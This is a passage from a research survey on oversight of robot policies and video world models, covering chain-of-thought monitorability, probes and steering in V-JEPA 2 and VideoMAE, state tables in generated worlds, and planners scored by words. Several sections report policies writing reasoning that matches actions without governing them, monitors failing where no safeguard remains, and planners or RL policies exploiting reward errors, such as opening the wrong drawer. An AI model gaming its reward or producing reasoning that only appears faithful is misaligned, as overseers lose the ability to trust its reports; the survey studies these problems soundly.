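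They also proved that passing every check is necessary for the text to govern the action, but not sufficient. A policy can compute its path from the images and separately write text that matches it. The reward doesn't distinguish this from text that governs the path, because changing either one to match the other removes the mismatch. *WorkDrive* (2026) also rewards a driving model for agreement between its declared manoeuvre and the curve of its path, so the same doubt applies. Repeating the edits after training would settle whether the text governs the path.

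In 66 driving scenes with artificial hazards, such as a fallen cyclist, the planner trained with the critic recognised the hazard and responded consistently 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes compared with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring and its conditions

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons to expect that reading a language model's written reasoning can catch misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a transformer has to write out intermediate steps because the text serves as its working memory. On easier tasks, it may still tend to reveal its intentions in the text. They called this opportunity fragile because rewarding the text could teach a model to write what graders like, more reinforcement learning could make the text harder to read, and new architectures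 could let models reason in latent representations instead of text.

Later work on language models gives reasons for both hope and worry about such checks. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Emmons and colleagues in which forcing a wrong intermediate step into the text changed the final answer accordingly. They also cite a 2026 paper by Shiromani and Richter, which found that monitors with good average scores failed on exactly the inputs where no other safeguard remained. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes further training to make reasoning easier to monitor. Architecture is already a concern as well. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a September 2026 result that deep recurrent models, which do more of their reasoning in latents, were less robustly monitorable in one setting.

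Robots have an extra link to check. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that an agent's chain continues from reasoning to action, and that each link has its own limits. A robot's reasoning has to be converted into motor commands, whereas a language model's answer is made of the same tokens as its reasoning.

The necessity condition mostly fails for short movements. DeepThinkVLA performed as well without text as with the text it generated. The condition can hold when the text stores something the cameras no longer show. One RMBench task requires the robot to press a button a given number of times, and the robot's list of past subtasks is the only record of the count. Yang and colleagues found that their model succeeded 74% of the time on this task, but 1% without the training loss for writing subtasks. When a monitor reads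 "pressed twice" in such a system, it is reading the memory that the next action depends on.

The habit of revealing intentions is also weaker evidence here, because many robot policies learn to write by imitating annotations that people or other models added to demonstrations. Such a policy writes what an annotator would have written about the scene, so there is good reason to expect the text to be plausible but little reason to expect it to reveal the policy's actual intentions.

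Training pressure is the most difficult condition to handle, because the rewards meant to strengthen the link from text to action apply to the text. In Foutter and colleagues' work, Google's Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also graded the final planner, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's criteria for consistency. When the text has been edited, rewarding only the path would put less pressure on what the policy writes.

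### Robots that stop writing

The strongest reason to avoid written reasoning is that it slows decisions. Lu and colleagues report that embodied chain-of-thought policies make 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same architecture without the text. To test whether the delay brings any benefit, they trained three versions of each policy. The first learned no reasoning. The second learned to write reasoning that its action expert then read. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same reasoning, but an attention mask kept its action expert from reading it.

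| Test | No reasoning | Expert reads the text | Expert can't read the text | Time to an action, reading / not reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME counting tasks | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 220 / 127 ms |
| RMBench, four tasks | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 236–294 / 169–171 ms |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 495 / 147 ms |
| Driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 / 127 ms |

Training the policies to write text improved them, but having the expert read that text added no measurable benefit. This makes sense because the policy writes the text from images and an instruction that the expert can already see, so the text gives the expert extra computation but no new information. On the first two tests, both reasoning versions also kept a list of past subtasks that they could use for later actions, so part of their advantage there comes from memory.

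Text training shaped the latents in a way that helped control, which is encouraging for language grounding. But this result also gives the developer a reason to switch the text off, which would make monitoring harder. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses reasoning in training and discards it before deployment. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning helps by shaping representations and that writing it out can be a burden.

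Other developers keep the intermediate step but change its form. *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) replaces the text with a few tokens of visual evidence. This cut the time per step on the BridgeData V2 dataset from 8.4 to 0.37 seconds, and the system had the highest success rate on most of its benchmarks. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) moves the reasoning into continuous latents and generates no text when the robot runs. *LaST0* (2026) trains its latents to predict future images, 3D point clouds and robot states, on the grounds that language describes physical properties poorly, which is a reasonable claim about grip force.

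*Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) gives an overseer more to inspect, because it compresses the reasoning of a text-writing teacher into a few latents that a decoder can turn back into words. Those words would still need the tests above, since a decoder trained to produce sensible sentences could produce them even when the action expert uses the latents in a way the sentences don't describe.

Lu and colleagues suggest that, on tasks that don't need a memory, TacitVLA could write its reasoning while the robot is already moving, to help people interpret what the robot is doing. Neither the current movement nor any later one would depend on that text, so editing it would not correct the robot's behavior. Like a probe's output, the text would be useful only to the extent that it predicts the movement.

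Speed is a much weaker argument against written subgoals when each one lasts several seconds. On LIBERO, the robot needs a new action every 250 milliseconds, and the version that waited for its text took 495 milliseconds. On RMBench, each plan takes 7 to 11 seconds to carry out, and writing the next subtask takes at most 1.1% of that time. A developer could therefore have the robot write the subtask and wait for a monitor to compare it with the camera image before moving.

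## Looking for human concepts in video world models

When a robot writes down its next subtask, an overseer can read and check it. A video world model usually produces only frames or latents, so to learn whether a predicted future contains a broken cup, the overseer has to inspect the generated frames or find the concept inside the network. Training on text can help with finding the concept, but only if the text helped shape the latents.

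### How words reach a video model

Video generators that accept prompts seldom learn language from scratch. A separate network, trained earlier on text, turns the prompt into one vector per token. In their survey of interactive video world models, Liu and colleagues give the language model T5 as an example. The video network then commonly reads these vectors through cross-attention. If $h$ is the latent of one image patch and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the token vectors, the patch receives

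$$\Delta h = \sum_j a_j W_V t_j, \qquad a_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h)\cdot(W_K t_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The weights $a_j$ sum to 1, $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared, and the matrices $W$ are learned. A patch where a cup is forming can therefore take more from the token "cup" than from "table". Video training usually adjusts the matrices and leaves the text network frozen, so the word vectors keep their earlier meaning. The link from a word to a picture lies in the matrices and the layers after them, which are trained only to predict the video.

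That pressure is strong at the start of a video, when the prompt may be the only evidence that a cup should appear. It weakens once earlier frames show the cup, because the word "cup" in the prompt then adds little information.

*World-in-Context* (Alibaba, 2026) found a weak link between text prompts and viewpoint in a video generator. The paper compared two ways of specifying whether a scene appears in first person, in third person or from a free-floating camera. When only the text prompt specified the viewpoint, the model switched between first and third person in 6.25% of tests. With a learned token marking the viewpoint of each frame, it succeeded in 37.5%, although no training clip contained a switch. Fine-tuning on 500 clips with switches raised this to 93.8%.

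Part of the gain may come from timing, since the tokens apply to single frames and a prompt usually describes a whole clip. But timing doesn't explain why the text-only model produced nearly the same camera motion for first-person walking as for a free camera. With the tokens, the first-person view bobbed as if someone were walking. So a word that is clear to a person can still have little effect on the generator, even for something as visible as viewpoint.

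Some generators also let users trigger events by entering text while the video is running. V-JEPA 2, by contrast, learned from video without captions, so any human concept in its latents must come from the structure of the videos.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie models are among the best-known interactive generators. Genie 3, from 2025, lets a user move around a generated world for several minutes and type prompts that trigger events in it, according to BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, Claims It Can Create Video Game Worlds*. Google's *Ask a Techspert* adds that Genie simulates effects such as spilled water end to end, without a game engine. Any record of the spill must therefore be in the network's activations or in the frames it has already generated.

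Genie 4 followed in October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, users start a world from text and image prompts, and the characters can talk. Gemini models now plan in the background to keep the world consistent, according to *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026). But *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details can drift over time.

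The details that matter for ontology identification do not appear to be public for either model. They include how the network encodes a prompt, which layers receive it, what text accompanied the training videos, and whether Gemini's plan reaches Genie 4's generator as words or as latents. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 is a research preview for selected testers, so outsiders can't investigate these details themselves. If the plan is in words, someone at Google could read that a door is supposed to stay open. They would still need to check that the generator keeps it open, as with any written plan that a separate controller carries out.

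### Probes for physics and motion

Researchers have had better access to video encoders, which turn an existing clip into latents. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of three V-JEPA 2 models of different sizes and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in the pixels of masked patches.

The main test used IntPhys, a set of paired videos in which one video is physically possible and the other is not. In the impossible video, an object might vanish, a cube might turn into a cone, or a moving object might suddenly reverse. The two videos differ only at a single breakpoint, so a probe can't tell them apart by colour or texture. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, linear probes scored close to chance (50%) in the early layers. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%.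 The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but smaller versions did not do so reliably.

The early layers are a useful control because they show that the encoder had to process the input before a linear probe could succeed.

To study motion, Joseph and colleagues generated videos of a single ball whose speed, acceleration and direction they knew exactly. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only from the depth at which impossible events also became detectable. Direction followed the same pattern in videos with several objects.

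Joseph and colleagues also found that direction of motion was hard to control because it was represented by a circular code spread over tens of dimensions. The code works roughly as if 36 coordinates each responded to a different 10° range of directions. No single coordinate would mean "more to the left", and turning the encoded motion from "right" to "up" would require lowering some coordinates while raising others. Joseph and colleagues had to change dozens of dimensions together to control direction, whereas a few dimensions are often enough to steer a concept in language models.

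The probes for direction and for impossible events used nearly perpendicular parts of the latent, so finding each concept requires its own labelled examples. The two concepts do share some of the encoder's processing. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed the local processing of certain attention heads, performance on physics and on the order of events fell substantially, while the classification of still images hardly changed. This shows that the encoder needs those heads to compute the information, which a probe alone could not show.

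None of this required text. An earlier experiment, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, without a probe. It compared how well the model predicted the latents of possible and impossible videos. The prediction error was lower for the possible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs and in 62% of pairs from a harder benchmark, InfLevel. Multimodal language models of the time and comparable models that predict pixels scored around chance. Newer language models may do much better, but the result shows that a network can learn without text that objects don't vanish. The network doesn't label what it learns, however, and Joseph and colleagues could train their probes because the makers of the videos knew which ones were impossible.

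These findings would be harder to use in a planner built on V-JEPA 2 than the probe scores suggest. The probes for impossible events did best in the middle third of the encoder and got worse towards the output. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner, compares predictions of the encoder's output, so a check attached to those predictions would have less information to use. The planner also encodes each camera frame separately, so direction of motion would have to be read from several predicted grids. A predicted grid may also lack information that the encoder would extract from a real video.

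Human concepts are even harder to find in interactive generators. An encoder processes a finished clip once, whereas a diffusion generator passes each new frame or group of frames through the network several times as it removes noise. Joseph and colleagues left such generators out because spreading the computation over these steps complicates the analysis. A probe for "the cup is falling" would have to specify both the layer and the noise level, and might fail at another noise level in the same layer.

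### Steering towards "impossible"

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to control a concept as well as read it. A concept activation vector is the direction that a linear probe uses to separate examples of a concept from other examples. Alam trained such a probe on the sixth layer of VideoMAE-base, a small encoder, to detect impossible events, then added its vector to every patch of that layer. Adding enough of the vector made the probe classify all 72 test videos as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify them all as possible.

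The method almost guarantees this result. The probe computes a score $s = w \cdot f + b$, where $f$ is the average latent over all patches, and classifies the video as impossible if $s$ is positive. Adding $\alpha w / \|w\|$ to every patch changes the score to

$$s' = w \cdot \left(f + \alpha\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) + b = s + \alpha\|w\|.$$

A large enough $\alpha$ makes every score positive, whatever $w$ represents. A probe trained on random labels would behave the same way. Steering changed 25% of classifications in one direction and 75% in the other only because the probe had already classified about 75% of the videos as impossible, although only half were.

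Alam also added the vector at other layers and found that it had no effect after the sixth. It couldn't have had one, because the probe was reading the sixth layer and activations only flow forwards. The vector's 90° angle to the direction for left-right motion is also weak evidence, because two random directions in 768 dimensions usually meet within a few degrees of 90°.

The probe reached a modest accuracy of 70.1%. It was almost as accurate on the first layer, at 69.8%, so there was no sharp rise like the one in V-JEPA 2. This agrees with the results for the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models, which did not reliably show a sharp rise.

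A better test would measure something the probe was not trained on. VideoMAE learned to fill in missing pixels, so an experimenter could add the vector, run the rest of the network with its decoder, and see whether objects vanish from the reconstructed video. Alam lists generating video from steered latents as future work. Interactive generators are easier to test this way because every intervention produces frames a person can watch. If adding a "falling" vector made the cup fall in the next second of video, and a random vector of the same size did not, the generator would clearly be using something close to that concept.

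### Do text-trained backbones control robots better?

If text-trained backbones made better robot policies, developers would have a commercial reason to keep them and would get language grounding without extra work. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* They argue that comparing a VLA with a world-action model (WAM) mixes up three choices: the pretrained network developers start from, the loss on future observations, and the modules still used when the robot runs.

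Their recipe, the Just Action Model (JAM), works with any visual backbone. It combines the usual action loss with a "foresight" loss:

$$L = L_{\text{act}} + \lambda L_F, \qquad L_F = \text{mean}\,\big[1 - \cos(\hat{g}, g)\big].$$

Here $g$ is a frozen network's encoding of a later frame from the robot's recording, typically 16 steps ahead. A small extra module predicts $g$ from the backbone's latents for the current frame, and $\hat{g}$ is that prediction. The policy never generates an image, and the developers discard the module after training.

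Yu and colleagues trained JAM policies from an image-editing model, a self-supervised image encoder trained without text, and a vision-language model. They tested each policy once on each of the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, overall and for some of the changes the benchmark makes.

| Backbone | Parameters | Camera moved | Robot's starting state | Instruction changed | Layout changed | Overall |
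|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-editing (Ovis-U1) | 1.13 billion | 83.8 | 49.2 | 84.8 | 72.3 | 79.95 |
| Self-supervised (DINOv2-L) | 304 million | 55.4 | 39.1 | 80.7 | 73.2 | 70.39 |
| Vision-language (Qwen3.5-2B) | 2.0 billion | 80.8 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 84.5 | 81.14 |

The vision-language backbone came first, but only by about 18 tasks out of 1,506, which could easily be chance. The self-supervised backbone was clearly behind. Yu and colleagues warn that the effect of pretraining can't be isolated, because the backbones differ in architecture and in how the action expert connects to them. The backbones also differ greatly in size.

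The table also doesn't compare policies with and without text, because all three contain a network that learned from text. An image-editing model learns to follow written requests, so its pretraining involved language too. DINOv2 was trained without text, but the policy built on it still needs an instruction. A frozen language model, Qwen3-4B, encodes that instruction and passes it to the action expert.

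The most surprising results are in the column for changed instructions, where the vision-language backbone did worst. The gap was wider when Yu and colleagues trained with the action loss alone, with the vision-language backbone scoring 72.5% and DINOv2-L 86.5%. Action training may have damaged the vision-language backbone's language ability, whereas the separate text encoder was frozen. The test can't distinguish this from the possibility that the DINOv2 policy relied less on the words, which would do little harm when the scene still reveals the task.

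The loss also mattered. With the image-editing backbone, the success rate on changed instructions was 67.6% when the policy learned to generate the future image and 84.8% when it learned to predict the future encoding. With the video generator Wan, the same change raised the success rate from 78.7% to 92.6%. So a WAM's weakness with language may come partly from having to learn to generate every pixel, and not only from its backbone.

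Pretraining of some kind was clearly useful, since replacing Wan's weights with randomly initialised ones cut success on the ordinary LIBERO benchmark from over 97% to between 71% and 84%. But these results give developers little reason to prefer a vision-language model to an image or video generator. Developers who choose the generator for its speed or its modelling of physics may give up a backbone trained to answer in words without seeing any drop in performance.

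Yu and colleagues trained readouts to reconstruct the frame 16 steps ahead from a policy's latents for the current frame. Of the policies they compared, the JAM policy trained on future targets gave the most accurate reconstructions on average, so its latents contain a fair amount of information about the future. An overseer can also inspect the reconstructed frames without knowing the model's concepts, although the readout may have learned to produce a plausible future that the policy does not use.

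### Instructions in world-action models

WAMs learn from much more video than language. Each demonstration provides hundreds of images and movements but only one sentence, which many demonstrations share. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *JEPA-WAM* that this imbalance lets a policy recognise the task from the scene and patterns in the data, without connecting the instruction to anything.

Before training, their system uses a text-to-image generator to make 1,024 pictures of the finished task for each instruction. At every training step, it picks one of these pictures at random, converts it into a grid of latents with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, and pools the grid into 64 tokens. The video-prediction and action-prediction parts of the policy both receive these tokens, along with the instruction and the robot's state. The pictures don't match the robot's actual table, and they are deliberately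 varied. In the pictures of an egg on a plate, for example, the egg and the plate are among the few things that stay the same.

To test for shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained policies on 11 tasks that reuse the same objects and movements, such as handing over an egg or putting it on a plate. The data contained 150 demonstrations of each placing task and only 80 of each handover, so a policy that defaulted to the more common action would tend to place things. One test added distracting objects, some of them new to the robot. Another reworded the instructions, sometimes to resemble those for a different task. For example, "Give me the egg" became "pick up the egg and pass it to me", which starts like the instruction for putting the egg on the plate. Each policy attempted each task ten times in each setting on a real robot, and the person judging the attempts didn't know which policy was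 running.

| Policy | Familiar scenes and words | Distracting objects | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *π0* | 30.0% | 7.3% | 23.6% |
| Fast-WAM | 77.3% | 47.3% | 66.4% |
| JEPA-WAM | 87.3% | 74.5% | 80.9% |

Fast-WAM is the fairer comparison because JEPA-WAM starts from the same pretrained weights and adds only the pictures. Fast-WAM's success fell by 30 points when distracting objects appeared, which means that much of it had depended on the familiar scene. Rewording lowered its success by 11 points. JEPA-WAM's success fell by 13 points with distracting objects and 6 points with rewording.

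The pictures helped more with visual shortcuts than with linguistic ones. JEPA-WAM led by 14.5 points on reworded instructions, but it already led by 10 points with the familiar wording. The number of pictures also mattered. With only 64 per instruction, JEPA-WAM averaged 58.8% on the reworded versions of eight of the tasks, while Fast-WAM, which used no pictures, averaged 60.0%. With distracting objects, however, 64 pictures were enough to raise success from 45.0% to 61.2%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the drawings with 64 real frames from the demonstrations, the results were worse in every setting.

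An overseer can check the drawing for mistakes before the arm moves, such as a pear when someone asked for the egg. But a correct drawing is only weak evidence that the arm will do the right thing, because the policy also receives the sentence and the camera image and can depart from the drawing. An experimenter could test how closely the policy follows the drawing by keeping the sentence fixed and substituting a drawing made for another task.

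### Keeping the state outside the network

All the approaches so far have to find concepts in latents that training shaped for other purposes. Some developers avoid this search by storing the facts about a generated world in ordinary code and using the video model only to render that world.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, built such a system for games. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes programs, takes an image and a written description and creates a list of entities. Each entity has a box in three-dimensional space, an identity, a category, and properties such as health or membership of a faction. The agent also writes the rules. When the player acts, a small engine applies the rules and updates the list:

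$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t).$$

A fixed procedure then projects the boxes into the camera's view, and a pretrained video generator paints over them. The state $s_t$ includes things the camera can't see, such as a character standing behind the player.

Ontology identification is almost trivial in the engine. A goal or check about a character's health can refer directly to the variable called "health", and the rules define exactly what that variable means. Nobody has to train a probe to find it, and retraining the video generator cannot rotate it or blend it with another variable.

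The picture may still not match the state. Huang and colleagues tested this on 50 short combat scenes, with a vision-language model as the judge. The system showed the correct number of living characters in 94% of sampled frames, compared with 41% and 32% for two ordinary interactive generators. Its video showed a death in 98% of the cases where the engine recorded one, compared with 8% and 58%. These measures are lenient, because any dead character in any one of three frames counted as a success, even if the wrong one had died. The other generators also received the events only as text prompts, while this system's generator received the boxes. Still, the result suggests that prompts are a poor way to make a video generator keep track of who is alive.

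*ONEIRA* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) extended the idea to worlds that grow as the user explores. Oneira keeps a table with a row for each object, giving its name, box, whether it is present, and a state numbered 0, 1 or 2. State 0 is the default, and accompanying text describes the others, such as "the fire is out". A coding agent plans each interaction, an engine writes the outcome into the table, and the video generator then draws it. When new objects come into view, the system detects them in the generated frames and adds rows.

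On 100 test interactions, some with several identical objects in view, Oneira performed the requested action in 78% of cases and changed the right object in 82%. The best rival scores were 49% and 53%. Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the boxes, in which the generator had to pick out the object from text alone, and another without the camera guides. The first changed the right object in 61% of cases and the second in 62%, so both kinds of geometric guidance help the generator change the right object. In a memory test, the camera turned away from a changed object and came back. The object was still in its new state in 80% of 50 cases, so the picture did not match the table in the other 20%.

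Both systems leave much to the video generator. Huang and colleagues list fine shape, limb movement, deformation and secondary motion. In Oneira, an object has no box while it is moving. Suppose a character knocks a full cup off a shelf. The table can record that the cup has left the shelf and, later, that a cup is lying on the floor. The generator produces the fall, the splash and the force of the impact, and the table will list the cup as broken only if the agent planned for that or noticed it afterwards. Contact and force, which captions rarely mention, are missing here too.

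The table also records what the agent decided, since the engine writes the outcome there before the generator draws anything. In a game, whatever the engine writes is true. A robot's planner, however, needs to predict what a real cup will do, and rules written by a language model can be readable but wrong about physics. Replacing the rules with a learned network doesn't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues describe StatePlay and MASS, which keep named variables but learn how to update them, and warn that the errors can build up. Oneira's developers acknowledge that its actions are still discrete and that its physics is only as realistic as the video generator's, and they leave precise manipulation and robot control to future work.

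In a real kitchen, a perception model would have to fill in such a table. Both systems already use one to find objects in the first image. The link between the word "cup" and the thing on the desk would then be inside that model, which has latents of its own. If it labelled the metal pot of pens as a cup, every later entry about the cup would be easy to read but describe the wrong object.

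## Using a concept defined in words as a planner's objective

Mistaking a pot of pens for a cup does more harm in a planner's objective than in a perception model, where it puts one wrong entry in a table. The planner searches many possible futures and can pick one that scores highest only because its score is wrong. A longer search examines more futures, so it also encounters more scoring mistakes.

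The planner can fail because its world model makes a wrong prediction. For example, the model may predict that a cube will land on its target when the arm will drop it. The planner can also fail because its readout, the part that scores predicted futures, gives a wrong score. Stating the goal in words does not improve the predictions, and it requires a readout that correctly connects the words to what they refer to.

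### Ways to state the goal

| Objective | How the planner scores a future | A mistake it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image | Distance between the predicted latent and the photograph's latent | Treating a change in lighting as if it mattered |
| Text–image similarity | Similarity between a vector for the future and a vector for the instruction | Accepting the right objects in the wrong arrangement |
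| Vision-language model as judge | The judge's estimate that the frames show success | Accepting the right action on the wrong object |
| Questions about the future | Weighted probabilities of the desired answers | Ignoring damage that no question mentions |

V-JEPA 2-AC plans with goal images, while *Grounded World Model* uses text–image similarity, scoring a plan $a$ by $\cos(r(\hat{z}_a), t_\ell)$, where $\hat{z}_a$ is the predicted latent, $r$ is a fixed readout and $t_\ell$ is the vector for the instruction. In its simulated tests, the planner ranked trajectories proposed without reference to the instruction. This restricts the search to a limited set of movements, which leaves fewer scoring errors for the planner to exploit.

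Developers of reinforcement learning systems often use a vision-language model as the judge that assigns rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) tested open and proprietary models as judges and found none that excelled across tasks. Its own 8-billion-parameter judge still improved learning on a real robot more than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, and narrowed the gap with human-provided rewards. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can produce contradictory rewards for the same movement. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tunes the instruction on a small set of demonstrations before training begins, so that the judge predicts success better. However, a small set is unlikely to contain the unusual failures that appear later, as the policy trains.

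*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) uses a trained critic to score futures that the model has described in words. The critic estimates the distance in meaning between the predicted state and the goal state. In comparisons judged by people, choosing plans this way raised the system's Elo rating by 27% over writing a plan directly. The critic can't penalise an effect, such as a spill, that the predicted description leaves out.

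### Semantic World Models

Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, built a planner that answers questions about the future without predicting any pictures. They fine-tuned PaliGemma to take a camera image, a proposed sequence of actions and a question such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?" The model answers for the moment after those actions. The value of a plan $a$ from the current image $S$ is

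$$V(a) = \sum_i W_i\, p(A_i^* \mid S, a, Q_i),$$

where $A_i^*$ is the desired answer to question $Q_i$ and $W_i$ is its weight. For pushing two blocks together, the question of whether they touch has a weight of 0.8, and the question of whether they are closer has 0.2. If the model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the plan scores 0.58.

The planner starts from actions proposed by a policy trained on demonstrations and adjusts them to raise $V$. This raised average success from 14.4% to 81.6% on five simulated pushing tasks, and from 45.3% to 76.0% on three stacking tasks. A competing method, which generated the future image and then queried it, averaged about 45% on the pushing tasks and 47% on the stacking tasks. With new combinations of colour and shape, success on two pushing tasks rose from 54% to 82%. With question wordings absent from training, success was between 72% and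 86%. These results show that a planner can act on goals stated in words, at least for simple relations between blocks.

On three pushing tasks, the success rate fell from 80–86% to 46–58% when the planner started its search from random actions. The search may have been harder, or it may have reached actions for which the model's answers were wrong. Comparing those answers with the simulator's record of the failed attempts would distinguish between the two explanations.

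The training answers came from the simulator's exact object positions, which aren't available in a real kitchen. Berg and colleagues found that existing vision-language models could answer from images with 87–92% accuracy. Using those answers would make the method practical on real data, but the model being trained would then learn from the vision-language models' mistakes.

### The selection effect

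Suppose each candidate plan has a true value $V$, and the readout gives it a score $U = V + X$, where $X$ is an independent error. Let $V$ and $X$ both be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning plan scores about 4.6. Its expected true value is

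$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u,$$

which is half the score here, or about 2.3. The other half is error.

If the error has variance 4, the winning plan scores about 7.2, but its true value is only a fifth of that, about 1.4. The less accurate readout therefore selects a worse plan and gives it a higher score.

With a million candidates, the two winners would score 6.9 and 10.9, but their true values would be 3.4 and 2.2. So with independent normal errors, searching more candidates still finds better plans, but the winners' scores overstate their value by a growing amount.

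### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the true values are distributed as before but the error exceeds any $x \geq 1$ with probability $1/x^2$, the largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 38, while the best true value is only about 3.2. The planner then nearly always chooses the plan with the largest error, whatever its true value, so the chosen plan's true value is only about 0.08 on average. With a million candidates, the chosen plan scores around 1,200, but its true value is about 0.003 on average. Searching more candidates therefore makes the chosen plan worse on average, and in the limit it is no better than a plan picked at random.

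Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of plans scoring above a threshold falls back to the average over all plans as the threshold rises. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, the expected true value instead rises without limit, provided that true values have no upper bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that, in practice, optimisation should be restrained when error is heavy-tailed but can be pushed hard when it is light-tailed.

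Reinforcement learning usually restrains a policy with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from that of the starting policy. This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million attempts, as it would with the error above, and training raises that to once in 1,000. The average reward rises by roughly 10 or more, almost all of it due to error, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01 because the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time.

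Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for language and found that their scores looked light-tailed, though they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. A readout that outputs a probability can't make an enormous error, because its score never exceeds 1. But bad plans and good plans can still both score nearly 1, which leaves the planner no basis for choosing between them.

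### When longer planning makes plans worse

In practice, longer searches can lower success, which would not happen if the errors were independent and normally distributed. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that pursue a goal image. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner searches the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Tian, Wen and Li executed the current plan after every round.

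Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted cost was little better than chance at distinguishing these failures from successes (AUROC 0.51). Seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost no more than 8%.

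Their remedy is to train a small network to infer the robot's movement from consecutive predicted states, and to penalise plans whose actions don't match the inferred movement. If a plan contains a large push but the predicted states show a small one, the penalty is high. On Wall this raised success from 39% to 76% and made planning at most 3.1% slower. The check works because the planner has an exact record of the actions it proposed, but it has no such record for a condition like "the cup is intact".

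Another remedy, from *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), is to retrain the world model on the results of the planner's own actions, so that its training data includes the unusual states the planner reaches. Both remedies improve or check the world model's predictions, but neither would correct a readout that misrepresents the goal.

### The wrong drawer

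Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that kind of misunderstanding in rewards for robot learning. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a unit, using a reward model called Robometer that judges success from eight frames and the instruction. Success rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they rewarded actual completion, as recorded by the simulator, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose a statistically insignificant 1.6. The judge from *RoboReward* had much the same problem.

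Two common checks would have missed this, because success went up and Robometer separated successes from failures well (AUROC 0.85). But it could barely separate successes from wrong-drawer failures (AUROC 0.54). When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It detected that a drawer was opening but had not connected the words to a particular drawer.

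Training can make wrong-drawer failures more common even if they score slightly below successes. If training maximises reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. If every attempt scored its group's average and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would grow from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, because the other failures score much lower.

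Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, from the starting policy's attempts alone, whether training would increase wrong-object failures. They made seven of their nine predictions before training, and all nine were right. In a stacking task, for example, they predicted an increase in one of three arrangements. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

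They then changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, re-rendered the frames and scored those. Opening the upper drawer now earned no reward. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on the original reward and 10.8% after training on the corrected one. The correction relies on a simulator in which each drawer is a separate, known object, so it doesn't require finding the drawer in the reward model's latents.

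### The vault

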